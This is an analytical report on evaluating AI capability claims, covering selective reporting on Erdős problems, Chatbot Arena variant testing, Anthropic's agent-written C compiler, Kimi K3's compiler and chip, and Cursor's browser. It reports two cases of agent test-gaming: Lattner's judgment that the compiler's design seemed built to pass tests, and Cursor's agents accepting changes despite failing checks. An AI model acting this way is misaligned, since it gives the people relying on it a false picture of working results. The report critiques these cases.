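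A test in September 2026 produced something close to this pattern. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who catalogues the problems posed by Paul Erdős, chose 68 important unsolved ones. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), five models each got one attempt at every problem, with $300 and 72 hours per attempt. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%) and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts with larger budgets and varied setups. Across all its attempts, the model solved one of the original two problems six times out of six and the other four times out of four. It also solved three more problems, one in two of four attempts and the other two in one of three attempts each. It made between two and five attempts at most of the remaining problems without solving them. The 3% is therefore an average over a few problems that the model can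 solve, some of them every time, and many that it may not be able to solve at all.

OpenAI could truthfully have announced that its model had solved five open Erdős problems, and readers could not have known about the other 63 it had attempted. Adamczewski and Bloom complain that most AI mathematics news is reported this way. They quote the mathematician Terence Tao's remark that "successes are announced and failures are not", and call the result "a numerator without a denominator". Similarly, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that AI-written research papers are now cheap to generate, so a developer can submit many to conferences and announce only the acceptances.

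### The Leaderboard Illusion

The best-documented dispute over hidden attempts concerns Chatbot Arena, also known as LM Arena, the leaderboard where Meta submitted a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick. Visitors type a prompt, receive answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The leaderboard then uses a statistical method called Bradley-Terry to calculate the scores that best fit the votes.

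In April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies were testing many unreleased variants on the Arena and publishing only the score of the one they preferred. Using battles collected between January and March 2025, the researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4 and 10 from Google. Including the Arena's separate vision leaderboard brought Meta's total to 43.

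*The Leaderboard Illusion* says in its conference abstract that the company with 27 variants then made one model public, which ranked second. Meta's launch announcement, reproduced in Willison's *Llama 4*, credited a score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version" of Maverick. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the standard version, which people could download, ranked 32nd when the Arena tested it.

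Each score depends partly on skill and partly on luck in the voting, so the highest of several scores is likely to come from a lucky variant and, on average, overstates its skill. Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. A company that published only the higher score would have gained four places without improving the model. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

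LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference between their scores was ordinary noise. This is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because when scores are noisy, submitting several times raises the chance of getting a high one.

LMArena's side had a stronger case about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues had simulated it, and their paper gives two figures that are hard to reconcile, a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants and one of about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena objected that the result depended entirely on the spread of the simulated scores, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the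 Arena's side, adds that the simulation failed to separate finding a variant that is really better, which a leaderboard should help with, from finding one that got lucky.

The Arena's estimate of the effect of luck alone is more credible because it started from real voting data. But luck probably explains little of what happened with Llama 4, since Meta had found a version that Arena voters liked. Both sides also had a stake in the argument. Several of the paper's authors disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

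LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the leaderboard, had disclosed in a March 2024 policy that it tested unreleased models anonymously and shared the results privately with their developers. But the public couldn't see how many variants a company had tested before a particular score was published. In its first reply to the paper, the Arena stressed that it published a score only for the model that a company released. Willison was disappointed and thought this reply didn't address the paper's point that a company can look at the private scores before deciding which model to release.

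The Arena did make some changes. After the Llama 4 launch, it published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had submitted a customised model, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). In September 2025, it began marking the scores of privately tested models as "preliminary" until they had received enough new votes after release, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025). The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) also requires a company that shows a model on the site just before launch to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. However, companies may still test several variants privately. Singh and colleagues had wanted the Arena to limit each company to, say, three variants at a time and to publish every score permanently.

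New votes are a good way to correct for luck, because people cast them after the company has made its choice. Rerunning a demonstrated task after publication corrects for luck in the same way. In the example of the reliable and unreliable models, a success on the rerun favors the reliable model by 16 to 1, no matter how many failures the company hid beforehand.

### When a low success rate is enough

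A model that succeeds 5% of the time needs 20 attempts on average for each success. That rate is acceptable if failures are cheap and successes are easy to recognise. At $300 an attempt, 20 attempts at an Erdős problem cost $6,000, which is very little for an answer mathematicians have wanted for decades, and Lean identifies the correct proof automatically. A spammer who floods an app store can also tolerate a low success rate, since each rejection costs almost nothing.

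The price of a successful attempt can be misleading. GPT-6 Astra's solutions cost between $47 and $1,384 each. But nobody knew beforehand which problems the model could solve, so Epoch AI spent over $220,000 on all the attempts, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems solved.

Repeated attempts are much less useful when the check is unreliable. Suppose a model gets a task right 5% of the time and the check wrongly passes 5% of its bad results. Out of 1,000 attempts, about 50 good results and 48 bad ones pass, so someone who accepts whatever passes will be wrong about half the time. Ye cites work by Stroebl and colleagues showing that imperfect checks limit what repeated attempts can achieve. For a consulting report or a piece of historical research, an expert has to check every version by reading it, and reading twenty versions would take longer than writing the report.

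A low success rate also matters to anyone who wants early warning of new capabilities. In October 2025, the best score on a single run of FrontierMath's three lower tiers was 29%, but models had between them solved 57% of the problems at least once. Epoch AI argued that the second figure is a better guide to the near future, because if today's models sometimes find the right ideas, tomorrow's will probably find them reliably. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that a later model, GPT-5.4 Pro, scored 50%. This fits the argument, but only a problem-by-problem comparison could show whether the new model mostly solved problems that earlier ones had sometimes solved.

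### What a failure supports

A single failure also leaves a model's success rate uncertain. If a model fails its only attempt, the exact interval for that rate runs from 0% to 97.5%. In the example of the two models, the unreliable model is 4.75 times as likely to fail a given attempt as the other (95% versus 20%).

Critics can choose which results to show as easily as companies can. Someone who gives the reliable model 20 attempts has a 99% chance of seeing at least one failure, and can post only that one. A clip of a model failing at a silly task is therefore about as informative as a vendor's best run, and often less so.

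A model can fail a problem many times in a row and still have a small chance of solving it. In 2025, Epoch AI took ten FrontierMath problems that GPT-5 had failed to solve in 32 runs and gave it 100 more attempts at each. GPT-5 solved none of them. For a single problem, 132 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 2.8%. Epoch gave the example of a problem with ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. The model would solve that problem about once in 1,000 attempts and would need 709 attempts to have an even chance of succeeding at least once.

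A failure may also have nothing to do with the ability in question. If the harness crashes in half of all runs, whichever model is using it, the reliable model's success rate falls to 40% and the unreliable one's to 2.5%. A success still favours the reliable model by 16 to 1, but a failure favours the unreliable one by only 1.6 to 1. The best reason for treating successes and failures differently is that a bad setup is more likely to make a good model fail than to make a bad one succeed.

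A zero in the Erdős test could mean that a model found a correct argument but ran out of money while translating it into Lean. An OpenAI model's disproof of a famous Erdős conjecture about distances between points took 18 pages in ordinary writing, according to Epoch AI, and the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines.

Kirgis and colleagues show how to learn more from a failure. They gave agents two research questions from unpublished papers, one agent per question, and the papers' authors rejected both results. Two failures out of two are compatible with a success rate of up to 84%, so the count alone is weak evidence. A bug in the harness also crashed one agent's session 14 times and the other's five times. However, both agents left more than half their model budget unspent, and the logs showed poor choices of experiment that more money would not have fixed. The researchers then reran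 one question with a different model in its developer's own harness and saw most of the same mistakes.

This makes a broken harness an unlikely explanation and is decent evidence about those two models. The strongest model Anthropic had at the time could not be tested, because Anthropic had deliberately limited that model's ability to do frontier AI research.

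## Compilers and browsers written by agents

In February 2026, Anthropic published the code, with its full history, for a C compiler that a team of its Claude agents had written. Programmers began testing the compiler within hours, so readers can compare the company's account with what outsiders found.

C is an old programming language used for much of the world's basic software, including the kernel (the core) of the Linux operating system. A processor can't run C directly, so a compiler translates each C file into assembly language, a list of simple instructions for one kind of processor. An assembler turns those instructions into the binary codes the processor reads. A linker then joins the resulting files into one program and fills in the addresses where one file refers to something in another. Linux developers usually use GCC, a free compiler that thousands of people have worked on since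 1987.

### Sixteen agents and $20,000

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described telling 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler from scratch that could compile the Linux kernel. They wrote it in Rust, a newer programming language. Each agent worked without internet access in its own isolated workspace, with a copy of the shared code. To claim a job, such as handling "if" statements, an agent wrote a small file naming it, and any other agent that tried to claim the same job had to choose another. No agent was in charge, and each usually took the next most obvious problem. When a session ended, a short script started a new one.

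The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions. It cost just under $20,000 and produced about 100,000 lines of code.

According to Carlini, the compiler, CCC, could build a version of Linux that boots on x86, ARM and RISC-V processors. It could compile large programs such as the databases SQLite and PostgreSQL, as well as the game Doom. It also passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including GCC's "torture test" suite.

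Carlini also listed CCC's faults. An x86 computer starts up in an old 16-bit mode, and CCC's code for this stage came to over 60 kilobytes, but Linux allows only 32. CCC therefore uses GCC for this stage, which Carlini called cheating. CCC's assembler and linker were still buggy, so the demonstration video used GCC's. CCC couldn't build some projects, and the programs it did produce were less efficient than those GCC produces with all optimisation turned off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but didn't fully succeed, because new features and bug fixes often broke things that had worked.

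These admissions go against Anthropic's interest and are specific enough to check, which makes the rest of the account more believable. Carlini had also given the same task to models throughout the Claude 4 series, so Anthropic probably didn't pick it from many tasks because it went well. Earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. Most demonstrations don't come with a record of failures like this. The record would be even more useful if Carlini had said how many times Opus 4.6 tried.

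### Dividing the credit

Claude wrote the compiler, while Carlini worked mostly on the tests, the feedback and the rest of the agents' environment. Carlini found good test suites, wrote scripts for building open-source programs, watched for mistakes and designed new tests to catch them. The tests printed only a few lines at a time, because long output fills a model's context window. They also had a fast mode that ran 1% or 10% of the cases, because Claude can't tell time and would otherwise spend hours on testing. Carlini gave some agents special jobs, such as merging duplicate code or criticising the design.

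Carlini made two of his changes after the agents had run into trouble. For example, new features often broke old ones near the end, so Carlini built a system that tested each change and stopped it from breaking existing code.

The other change was a new test harness, which Carlini wrote after the agents got stuck on the Linux kernel. They had each been working on a different failing test or small program, but compiling the kernel is a single task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. The new harness used GCC as a reference. It compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with CCC. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug was not in the files CCC had compiled. If it failed, the harness could switch some of those files to GCC and try again to narrow down where the bug was. Halving the set each time would find one bad file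 among 2,844, the number in one outsider's build of the kernel, in about 12 rounds. The agents could then fix different bugs in different files at the same time.

Carlini wrote that agent teams work "without active human intervention". This is fair if it means that nobody wrote code for the agents or approved their steps. But both of these changes were interventions in the ordinary sense, because a person saw that the agents were struggling and removed the obstacle.

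Dividing the credit between the model and the harness by percentage makes little sense. Opus 4.5 could not compile a large project, which suggests that the result depended on the stronger model, although Carlini doesn't say whether the harness stayed the same. Opus 4.6 was stuck on the kernel until it got the GCC harness, so the result depended on that too. If removing either the model or the harness would lose the result, each could be given all the credit.

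Not every customer could supply what Claude needed for this project. Anyone can rent Claude and copy the script that restarts it, which is only a few lines long. GCC is harder to replace because it is a finished, reliable compiler for the same language, and the harness could compare CCC with it on any file in the kernel. A team that wants a compiler for a new language has no such reference and no torture tests. The project therefore shows that Opus 4.6 could write a flawed but working compiler when it had a good existing compiler, large test suites, and a system built by an expert to use them.

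### Building Linux again

On fresh installations of two common versions of Linux, CCC could not compile "Hello world", the short program that most programming courses start with. The compiler didn't look in the right folders for two standard files. A report of the bug was the first entry in the project's public list of problems and drew more than 200 comments. The bug was embarrassing but shallow, and a different setup could avoid it.

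A blogger published a more thorough test, *CCC vs GCC* (2026), on 8 February. The blogger compiled the x86 kernel with each compiler on identical virtual machines, using GCC for the 16-bit stage and the files already in assembly language. CCC compiled all 2,844 C files without an error, but the linker then reported 40,784 errors and produced no kernel. CCC had written faulty versions of two kinds of entry that the linker needs to connect the files.

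The blogger concluded that the claim about compiling the kernel "needs a footnote". Carlini had already disclosed some of the caveats, saying that CCC's own assembler and linker were buggy and that the video used GCC's. The failed build shows that someone with the public code and reasonable skill could not readily repeat the main result. It doesn't refute the claim that CCC can build Linux, because the blogger tried only one configuration on one family of processors.

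### From 1.1 to 158,000 times slower

The same blogger compiled SQLite with both compilers and timed 42 database operations. The two versions gave the same answers. GCC's version, compiled without optimisation, finished in 10.3 seconds, while CCC's took 2 hours and 6 minutes, 737 times as long. The slowdown varied enormously between operations, as these examples from *CCC vs GCC* show.

| Operation | GCC, unoptimised | CCC | Slowdown |
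|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a table | 0.051 s | 0.057 s | 1.1 times |
| Insert 100,000 rows | 0.065 s | 0.113 s | 1.7 times |
| Group rows and sort the groups by size | 1.218 s | 8.39 s | 6.9 times |
| Update selected rows | 0.016 s | 1.31 s | 82 times |
| Find rows whose value is in a second table | 0.020 s | 15.5 s | 777 times |
| Match two tables and group the results | 0.002 s | 52.5 s | 26,235 times |
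| Find rows whose value is not in a second table | 0.047 s | 7,432 s | 158,129 times |

The last operation took about 98% of CCC's total time. Without it, CCC's version would have been roughly 10 to 20 times slower than GCC's.

The blogger blamed the slowdown mainly on CCC's poor use of registers, the few fast storage slots inside a processor. CCC keeps copying values between them and memory. In a small test designed to show this effect, its code was about four times slower than unoptimised GCC code. According to the blogger, the small delay from this copying, together with some strain on the processor's cache, compounds over a billion steps into a 158,000-fold slowdown.

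The arithmetic is wrong. If every step takes four times as long, a billion steps take four times as long in total, or about 12 times with the blogger's allowance for the cache. GCC's version finished the operation in 0.047 seconds, far too little time for a billion steps. CCC's version almost certainly did much more work, perhaps because a bug made it repeat, for every row, something SQLite normally does once. The blogger didn't test for this, so the cause is unproved.

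The hardware site Chips and Cheese got much milder results. Its article *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler* is a spoof, written as revolutionary propaganda, that proposes solving CCC's speed problem with processors running at 20 to 30 gigahertz, but its measurements are real. The site ran the eight all-C programs from SPEC CPU2017, a standard set of processor benchmarks, on recent Arm, AMD and Intel cores. CCC's versions lost somewhat over 70% of the performance on average, so they took more than three times as long. The best case lost less than 35%. One program ran at about a quarter of its normal speed on the Intel and AMD cores and consistently crashed on the Arm one.

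The two sets of tests differ so much partly because none of the SPEC programs seems to have triggered whatever went wrong in SQLite's slowest operation. They also combine results differently. The blogger's figure of 737 comes from total time, which one very slow operation can dominate, while an average over eight programs reflects all of them. The comparison also depends on GCC's settings. In the blogger's register test, CCC was 4.2 times slower than GCC without optimisation and 41.6 times slower than GCC with it.

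The same afternoon's tests therefore let defenders of CCC truthfully say it was 1.1 times slower than GCC, and critics say it was 158,000 times slower. Neither tester had an obvious stake in the result, but their choice of workload changed it by far more than most vendors would exaggerate. The blogger published the scripts and all the results, so readers can see how much the overall result depends on one operation.

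### Random programs

Carlini's agents worked with the test suites for two weeks, so a 99% pass rate is weak evidence of how well CCC compiles programs the agents had never seen. John Regehr (2026), whose research group makes tools for testing compilers, tried CCC on random programs (fuzzing) to look for miscompilations, in which a compiler gives no error but produces a program that does the wrong thing. One of the group's tools, YARPGen, computes in advance what each random program should print. Another, Csmith, doesn't, so the tester compiles each program in two ways and compares the results. Someone had already reported that CCC miscompiled 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs.

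Whenever YARPGen exposed a miscompilation, Regehr shrank the program to a few lines and asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to fix the bug. After 11 fixes, an overnight run of about 200,000 YARPGen programs found no miscompilations, and neither did another run of about 200,000 Csmith programs. Each result is consistent with a miscompilation rate of up to about one in 54,000 programs of that kind.

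These clean runs came from Regehr's repaired copy. The compiler that Anthropic released got about one in seven Csmith programs wrong. Most of the bugs involved the sizes and signs of whole numbers. For example, one optimisation treated many unsigned 32-bit numbers as if they fitted into the signed format, which can't hold anything above about 2.1 billion. Regehr compared the bugs to the mistakes of someone who hadn't read the C standard closely, and didn't think the group had ever found a similar one in GCC.

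Mature compilers still have bugs. *GapForge* (2026) describes a fuzzer that found four miscompilations and eight crashes in GCC and LLVM, another major compiler system, using programs it generated within a 24-hour limit. But according to Regehr, random testing of such compilers mostly finds bugs in their optimisers, which do complicated work that CCC hardly attempts.

Eleven repairs were enough for CCC to handle the kinds of program that the two tools generate. That small number bears on a prediction by Chris Lattner, who built the Clang compiler. After reading CCC's code, Lattner (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, wrote that several design choices seemed meant to pass tests, and expected CCC to do badly beyond its test suite. He was right that the tests had missed some ordinary C, but CCC needed less repair than his prediction suggested. Regehr thought CCC could easily have been too specialised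 for any repair to make it general. He has no doubt that there are more bugs in the parts of C that the tools don't cover.

CCC does worse on programs that a compiler should reject. In *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler*, a veteran compiler writer tested it on examples from a book about the C standard. It handled several rare features, including complex numbers and intricate rules about where a name is valid, but it also accepted code that C forbids, such as arithmetic on whole data structures. Chips and Cheese got it to compile a program that GCC rejects because the types don't match.

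The compiler writer thinks the agents left out checks for invalid code because models learn from published code, nearly all of which is valid, and so see few examples of what to reject. Carlini's tests may also have mostly checked whether valid programs worked, which would have given the agents little reason to add the missing checks. Someone could help decide between these explanations by giving the agents a free collection of tests for the 80 relevant clauses of the C standard and seeing whether they add the checks.

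### Learned or copied code

Carlini called CCC a "clean-room implementation" because the agents had no internet access. The term traditionally means that the people writing the new program have never seen the old one's code, a stricter standard that Claude doesn't meet. Lattner wrote that the code of GCC and LLVM was clearly in Claude's training data and that Claude had effectively translated large parts of both into Rust. CCC's internal language has instructions with the same names as LLVM's. The first major change in the repository already set out the basic architecture, as one would expect from an author who knew how compilers are usually structured.

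Lattner doesn't hold this against Claude, having learned from GCC while building Clang, but he also mentioned reports that CCC contained standard header files and utility code strongly resembling existing versions. In *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler*, a compiler writer who suspected copying searched for a selection of the comments in CCC's code and found no matches. This is some evidence against wholesale copying of text, but the search would not detect code that Claude had translated from another programming language.

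The line between learning and copying matters a great deal for copyright. It matters less for judging what the model can do, because a customer mainly needs to know whether the next task will have as many precedents. Lattner called CCC a "competent textbook implementation", about what a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project, and saw nothing novel in it. Regehr thought that many programmers couldn't write a compiler this capable in six months, but that specialists wouldn't consider it even a useful prototype. These judgments are consistent. In February 2026, Claude could implement a known design at a scale that would have taken people months, but nobody found a new idea in the result.

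### MiniTriton

MiniTriton, the compiler that Kimi K3 built for Moonshot's July launch, seems to have done much better on speed than CCC, which couldn't match GCC even with GCC's optimisation turned off. MiniTriton was modelled on Triton, a widely used compiler for GPU kernels. Moonshot AI wrote that on an Nvidia L20 chip, MiniTriton matched or outperformed Triton and torch.compile, another established compiler, "across supported roofline benchmarks".

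But the comparison was narrower than CCC's. "Supported" presumably means that MiniTriton could handle the programs, so a program it couldn't compile would not count against it. A roofline benchmark compares a program's speed with the maximum that the chip's arithmetic units and memory allow. If a simple kernel spends most of its time waiting for memory, a basic compiler and an excellent one may both get close to that limit and score about the same.

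The choice of kernels can decide such a comparison. In *AI as a Compiler* (2026), language models translated twelve Triton kernels directly into low-level code for Nvidia chips. The results ran at 0.83 to 2.23 times the speed of Triton's own output. If the paper had left out the slower kernels, it could have reported that the models matched or beat Triton on every kernel tested.

Moonshot AI also used MiniTriton to train nanoGPT, a small language model, and reported "only minor divergence" between the model's error during training and the reference. This is a good test of whether the parts of the compiler work together, but a weaker test of whether every calculation is right, because training can often tolerate small errors. The divergence could come from harmless rounding differences or from a bug.

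Outsiders could test MiniTriton's speed because its code is public, but none appear to have done so by early December 2026. *Kimi K3 — Research Notes & Open-Source Capability Inventory* (2026), which outsiders compiled by checking the live page of each project in the K3 release, includes MiniTriton's repository and notes that it is labelled a demonstration rather than a product. Two other write-ups repeat claims about its speed, but both describe Moonshot's own technical report, so neither is independent confirmation. 吕 (2026), in *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计*, reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that MiniTriton outperformed Triton, and *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* states that it matches or beats Triton on "core benchmarks". Both omit the word "supported", which Moonshot's report includes.

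Publishing the code makes a test possible, but somebody still has to run the test. CCC had an advantage because millions of programmers know C and people like Regehr had testing tools ready.

### Cursor's browser

On 14 January 2026, a few weeks before CCC appeared, the coding startup Cursor announced that its agents had spent close to a week building a web browser from scratch, writing over a million lines of code. Cursor published the code as FastRender. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026) describes how Cursor organised hundreds of agents. Planners divided up the work, workers did it, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete.

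The pseudonymous programmer embedding-shapes (2026) examined the code two days later and reported, in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, that the browser failed to compile, with 34 errors. None of the latest 100 versions in the repository compiled cleanly. Recent changes had been accepted even though the project's automatic checks were failing. Cursor's post included a video of the browser but didn't explain how to build it or identify a version that worked.

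Cursor's post had never said that the browser worked. A commenter in embedding-shape's Hacker News thread contrasted the post's cautious wording with the chief executive's less careful statement on Twitter, "We built a browser with GPT-5.2 in Cursor". The chief executive also said that the rendering engine, which turns a page's code into a picture, was "from-scratch" and included a custom system for running JavaScript. Another commenter, nindalf, checked the list of outside components and found rquickjs, a package for running JavaScript, as well as html5ever and cssparser, which belong to an existing browser engine called Servo. nindalf concluded that FastRender was just Servo "with extra steps".

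That conclusion went too far. Willison had a version of FastRender running by 19 January and found its pages legible and mostly correct. They also had obvious glitches, which he took as a sign that FastRender wasn't just wrapping an existing engine. The two Servo components read a page's code, but they don't work out where everything goes on the screen or draw it. So "from scratch" was an exaggeration, but the agents had written a good deal of a browser. Willison had predicted that somebody would build a browser mostly with AI by 2029, and he was surprised to see something this capable so soon.

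In a second post, *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, Willison (2026) interviewed the engineer behind the project and described it as research into coordinating large numbers of agents. A browser with glitches is a respectable result for such research, but a hundred consecutive versions that don't compile are harder to excuse, because they suggest that the agents weren't regularly checking whether their work fitted together. Carlini's system for testing every change addressed much the same problem. Cursor and Carlini used different models on different tasks, so the comparison is loose, but it supports giving the harness a large share of the credit for CCC.

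embedding-shapes then tried building a browser with an agent. The result, which Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, called "really impressive", took one person and one Codex agent three days. It has 20,000 lines of code and no outside Rust packages, although it relies on the operating system to draw text and images. FastRender had about 1.6 million lines by then, 80 times as many.

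The two browsers have different features, so this isn't a fair comparison. Still, one person's guidance seems to have substituted for most of the agents, at least for displaying ordinary pages. Cursor had concluded that putting more agents on a problem works better than it expected, but the smaller browser makes it hard to know how much of FastRender was due to the number of agents.

### What the code leaves open

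Access to the code let outsiders establish within weeks what CCC could compile, how fast the programs it compiled ran and what kinds of bugs it had. Outsiders showed within two days that Cursor's published code didn't build. Readers can accept these findings without trusting either company, and neither company can withdraw them.

The code shows much less about the people involved. In *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler*, a compiler writer guessed that Anthropic had given Claude a detailed specification of how CCC's parts should fit together. Carlini wrote that the instructions covered some aspects of the design but gave no detail on how to implement them. The finished compiler is compatible with both accounts, and Anthropic had not released the prompts. Carlini's harness saved the output of every session to a log file, so the logs and prompts together could probably show who was right.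 Critics of FastRender similarly suspected from the repository's history that a person had been choosing which changes to accept, but they couldn't be sure.

Readers also can't tell from the published code whether Carlini abandoned earlier attempts with Opus 4.6, or whether Cursor first tried and failed to build something else, such as a spreadsheet.

A fuller release is possible. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) comes with the compiler before and after each round of repairs, the defects in order of discovery, and transcripts of an agent fixing them. Readers can count the defects and look for human help, at least during the repairs.

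Even a complete record of one project doesn't show how the model would do on a task with fewer tests. In *Kaizen* (2026), researchers had language models translate scientific and other computationally demanding programs from CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming GPUs, into OpenMP, another system for running calculations in parallel, then compared the translations with the originals on many varied inputs. Some translations that compiled and passed the program developers' tests gave wrong answers on inputs those tests didn't cover. For one program, the share of translations that compiled reached as high as 100%, but none were correct.

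## Chips designed in simulation

Programmers were compiling their own code with CCC within hours of its release, but nobody can try out a chip design that quickly. Until a factory makes the chip, the design is a set of files, and people usually run it by having a computer calculate what the circuit would do. Manufacturing takes months and can cost millions. When an AI company announces that its model has designed a chip, the work has therefore usually stopped well before manufacturing, and how much the announcement proves depends on the stage the work reached.

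### From specification to silicon

In March 2026, Verkor, a company that builds chip-design agents, published an unusually detailed account of the early steps. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes how the company's agent of the same name designed a small processor, VerCore, in 12 hours.

A chip begins with a *specification* of what it must do. VerCore's was 219 words long and described a simple processor that runs instructions from RISC-V, a free, public standard, with a target clock rate of 1.6 GHz. Later steps mostly check the design against the specification, so a mistake in the specification can get through all of them. Zihao Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, gives the example of an instruction to "preserve throughput", which has several possible meanings. An AI assistant may pick the wrong one and then write tests that confirm it.

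Engineers next write the *logic description*, code called RTL (for register-transfer level) that describes what the circuit computes and stores on each tick of its clock. Writing it exposes questions the specification left open, such as what the rest of the processor should do while a slow multiplication finishes.

In *verification*, a simulator runs the RTL one clock cycle at a time, and engineers compare the results with a trusted reference. Design Conductor used Spike, a software model of a RISC-V processor, as its reference. The comparison showed that after a jump, VerCore carried out an instruction it should have skipped. Simulation can find faults like this in how the parts work together, but only in the cases someone tests.

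*Synthesis* software then turns the RTL into standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits such as logic gates and one-bit stores. A library lists the available cells with their sizes and delays. Synthesis gives the first realistic estimate of the chip's size and rejects code that runs in a simulator but doesn't correspond to any circuit.

*Placement and routing* software positions each cell and draws the wires, which shows whether everything fits. On the small chip in *MAC units for a 2x2 int8 systolic array on Tiny Tapeout* (2026), cells could fill only about 60–70% of the space, because wires and power lines needed the rest. The wires also slow signals down, so *timing analysis* then checks whether every signal can arrive before the next clock tick.

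*Tape-out* means sending the finished layout to a factory. Before that, software checks that the layout obeys the factory's drawing rules and matches the intended circuit. A design that works in simulation can fail these checks. Tape-out also shows that somebody was willing to pay for the chip. Krishna and colleagues put the price of a single tape-out at up to tens of millions of dollars.

*Fabrication* shows how many chips have defects. *Measurement* then gives the real speed, power use and temperature, and tests the assumptions behind all the earlier steps. Those assumptions often fail. Zihao Wang cites a 2024 survey in which only 14% of chip projects reported success with their first silicon. A vendor sponsored the survey and the respondents judged their own success, but they were mostly professional teams that had presumably run all the usual checks.

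Designers can get some physical evidence before tape-out by loading the RTL onto an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable logic and wiring. An FPGA runs a design much faster than a simulator does, so it can expose bugs that take a long time to appear. It gives little information about the final chip's speed or power use, because that chip will have different cells and wires.

### K3's chip at 100 MHz

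K3's chip design got as far as timing analysis. Moonshot AI reported that K3 used open-source tools to design a chip of under 4 mm² with 1.46 million standard cells in a single 48-hour run. The design "closes timing at 100 MHz" and generates over 8,700 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second in simulation. Digital Citizen's *Kimi K3 AI model reportedly designed a functional inference chip* gives more exact figures of 3.981 mm² and 8,721 tokens per second.

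At 100 MHz, the clock ticks every 10 nanoseconds. In that time, a signal has to leave one storage cell, pass through the logic and wires, and reach the next. The timing tool adds up the estimated delays along every path and calculates the time left over, called slack:

$$\text{slack} = T_{\text{clock}} - t_{\text{path}}$$

(The full calculation also allows for the time a storage cell needs to register its input.) A design closes timing when no path has negative slack. Engineers can check this by calculating the delay of the slowest path, without running the chip.

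The delays depend on temperature, voltage and how well the factory made the chip, so engineers repeat the analysis under several combinations of good or bad conditions, called "corners". In *MAC units for a 2x2 int8 systolic array on Tiny Tapeout*, no version of the chip, including the original, met its clock period at 125 °C and 3.0 volts. Moonshot's launch post doesn't give the corners at which K3's chip closed timing or the power it would use. The claim is still easy to believe, because 100 MHz is a modest target that leaves a lot of time for each signal.

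The throughput figure is also a calculation. The simulator counts the clock cycles the circuit needs for each token, and dividing the clock rate by that count gives the throughput. The simulated chip need not have produced 8,700 tokens or run for a full second. If a real version ran at only 80 MHz, its throughput would drop to about 7,000 tokens per second.

### A library without a factory

K3 used the Nangate 45nm library. *Toward Sustainable and Transparent Benchmarking for Academic Physical Design Research* (2026) lists this library in its references with FreePDK45, a free design kit from North Carolina State University that models a generic 45-nanometre process for teaching and research. No factory is known to run that process, so nobody could have K3's layout manufactured as it stands. To make the chip, a team would have to take the RTL and redo every step from synthesis onwards with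 a real factory's kit.

K3 could have used a real process. *Toward Open-Source Chiplets for HPC and AI* (2025) notes that several open kits for manufacturable processes have appeared in recent years, though not for advanced ones. One is for a 130-nanometre process from the American manufacturer SkyWater. *Bringing Chip Tapeout Into University Education* (2026) reports that the Technical University of Denmark used this process for a student chip in spring 2026. K3's chip would probably run more slowly in that process, and it would take up about 33 mm² if area grows with the square of the feature size.

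The free library makes the work easier for outsiders to check. Factories usually keep the kits for their advanced processes confidential, which makes designs that use them hard to reproduce. Moonshot published K3's design as a repository called nano-kpu, so anyone can run it through the same free tools and check whether they get the same area and timing figures. According to *Kimi K3 — Research Notes & Open-Source Capability Inventory*, the repository is explicitly labelled a demonstration.

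### Half a million weights

Moonshot AI described the chip as serving "a nano model built on its own architecture". It didn't give the model's size in the launch post, but its other figures narrow the range of possible sizes considerably.

At 100 million ticks and 8,721 tokens per second, the chip spends about 11,500 ticks on each token. It stores two four-bit weights per byte, so its 0.277 MB of memory holds at most about 554,000 weights. The real limit is lower because the chip also has to store its intermediate results. K3 itself has about five million times as many weights.

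A model this small would make the speed unremarkable. If the chip uses every weight once per token, it needs about 48 multiplications per tick, which is well within reach of 1.46 million cells. *AIChipBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which agents design circuits for running language models. Its reference circuit for a model with 0.8 billion weights takes 31.5 million ticks per token, or about 25 weights per tick. So K3's chip may need to do only about twice as much per tick as an ordinary design.

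The weights could instead come from memory outside the chip. A 4 mm² chip has room for perhaps a hundred ordinary connections around its edge. If each carried one bit per tick, about 290,000 weights could arrive per token, and even connections ten times faster would deliver only about 3 million. Logic cells could also store weights, but each weight would need four one-bit cells, so all 1.46 million cells would hold only 365,000 weights.

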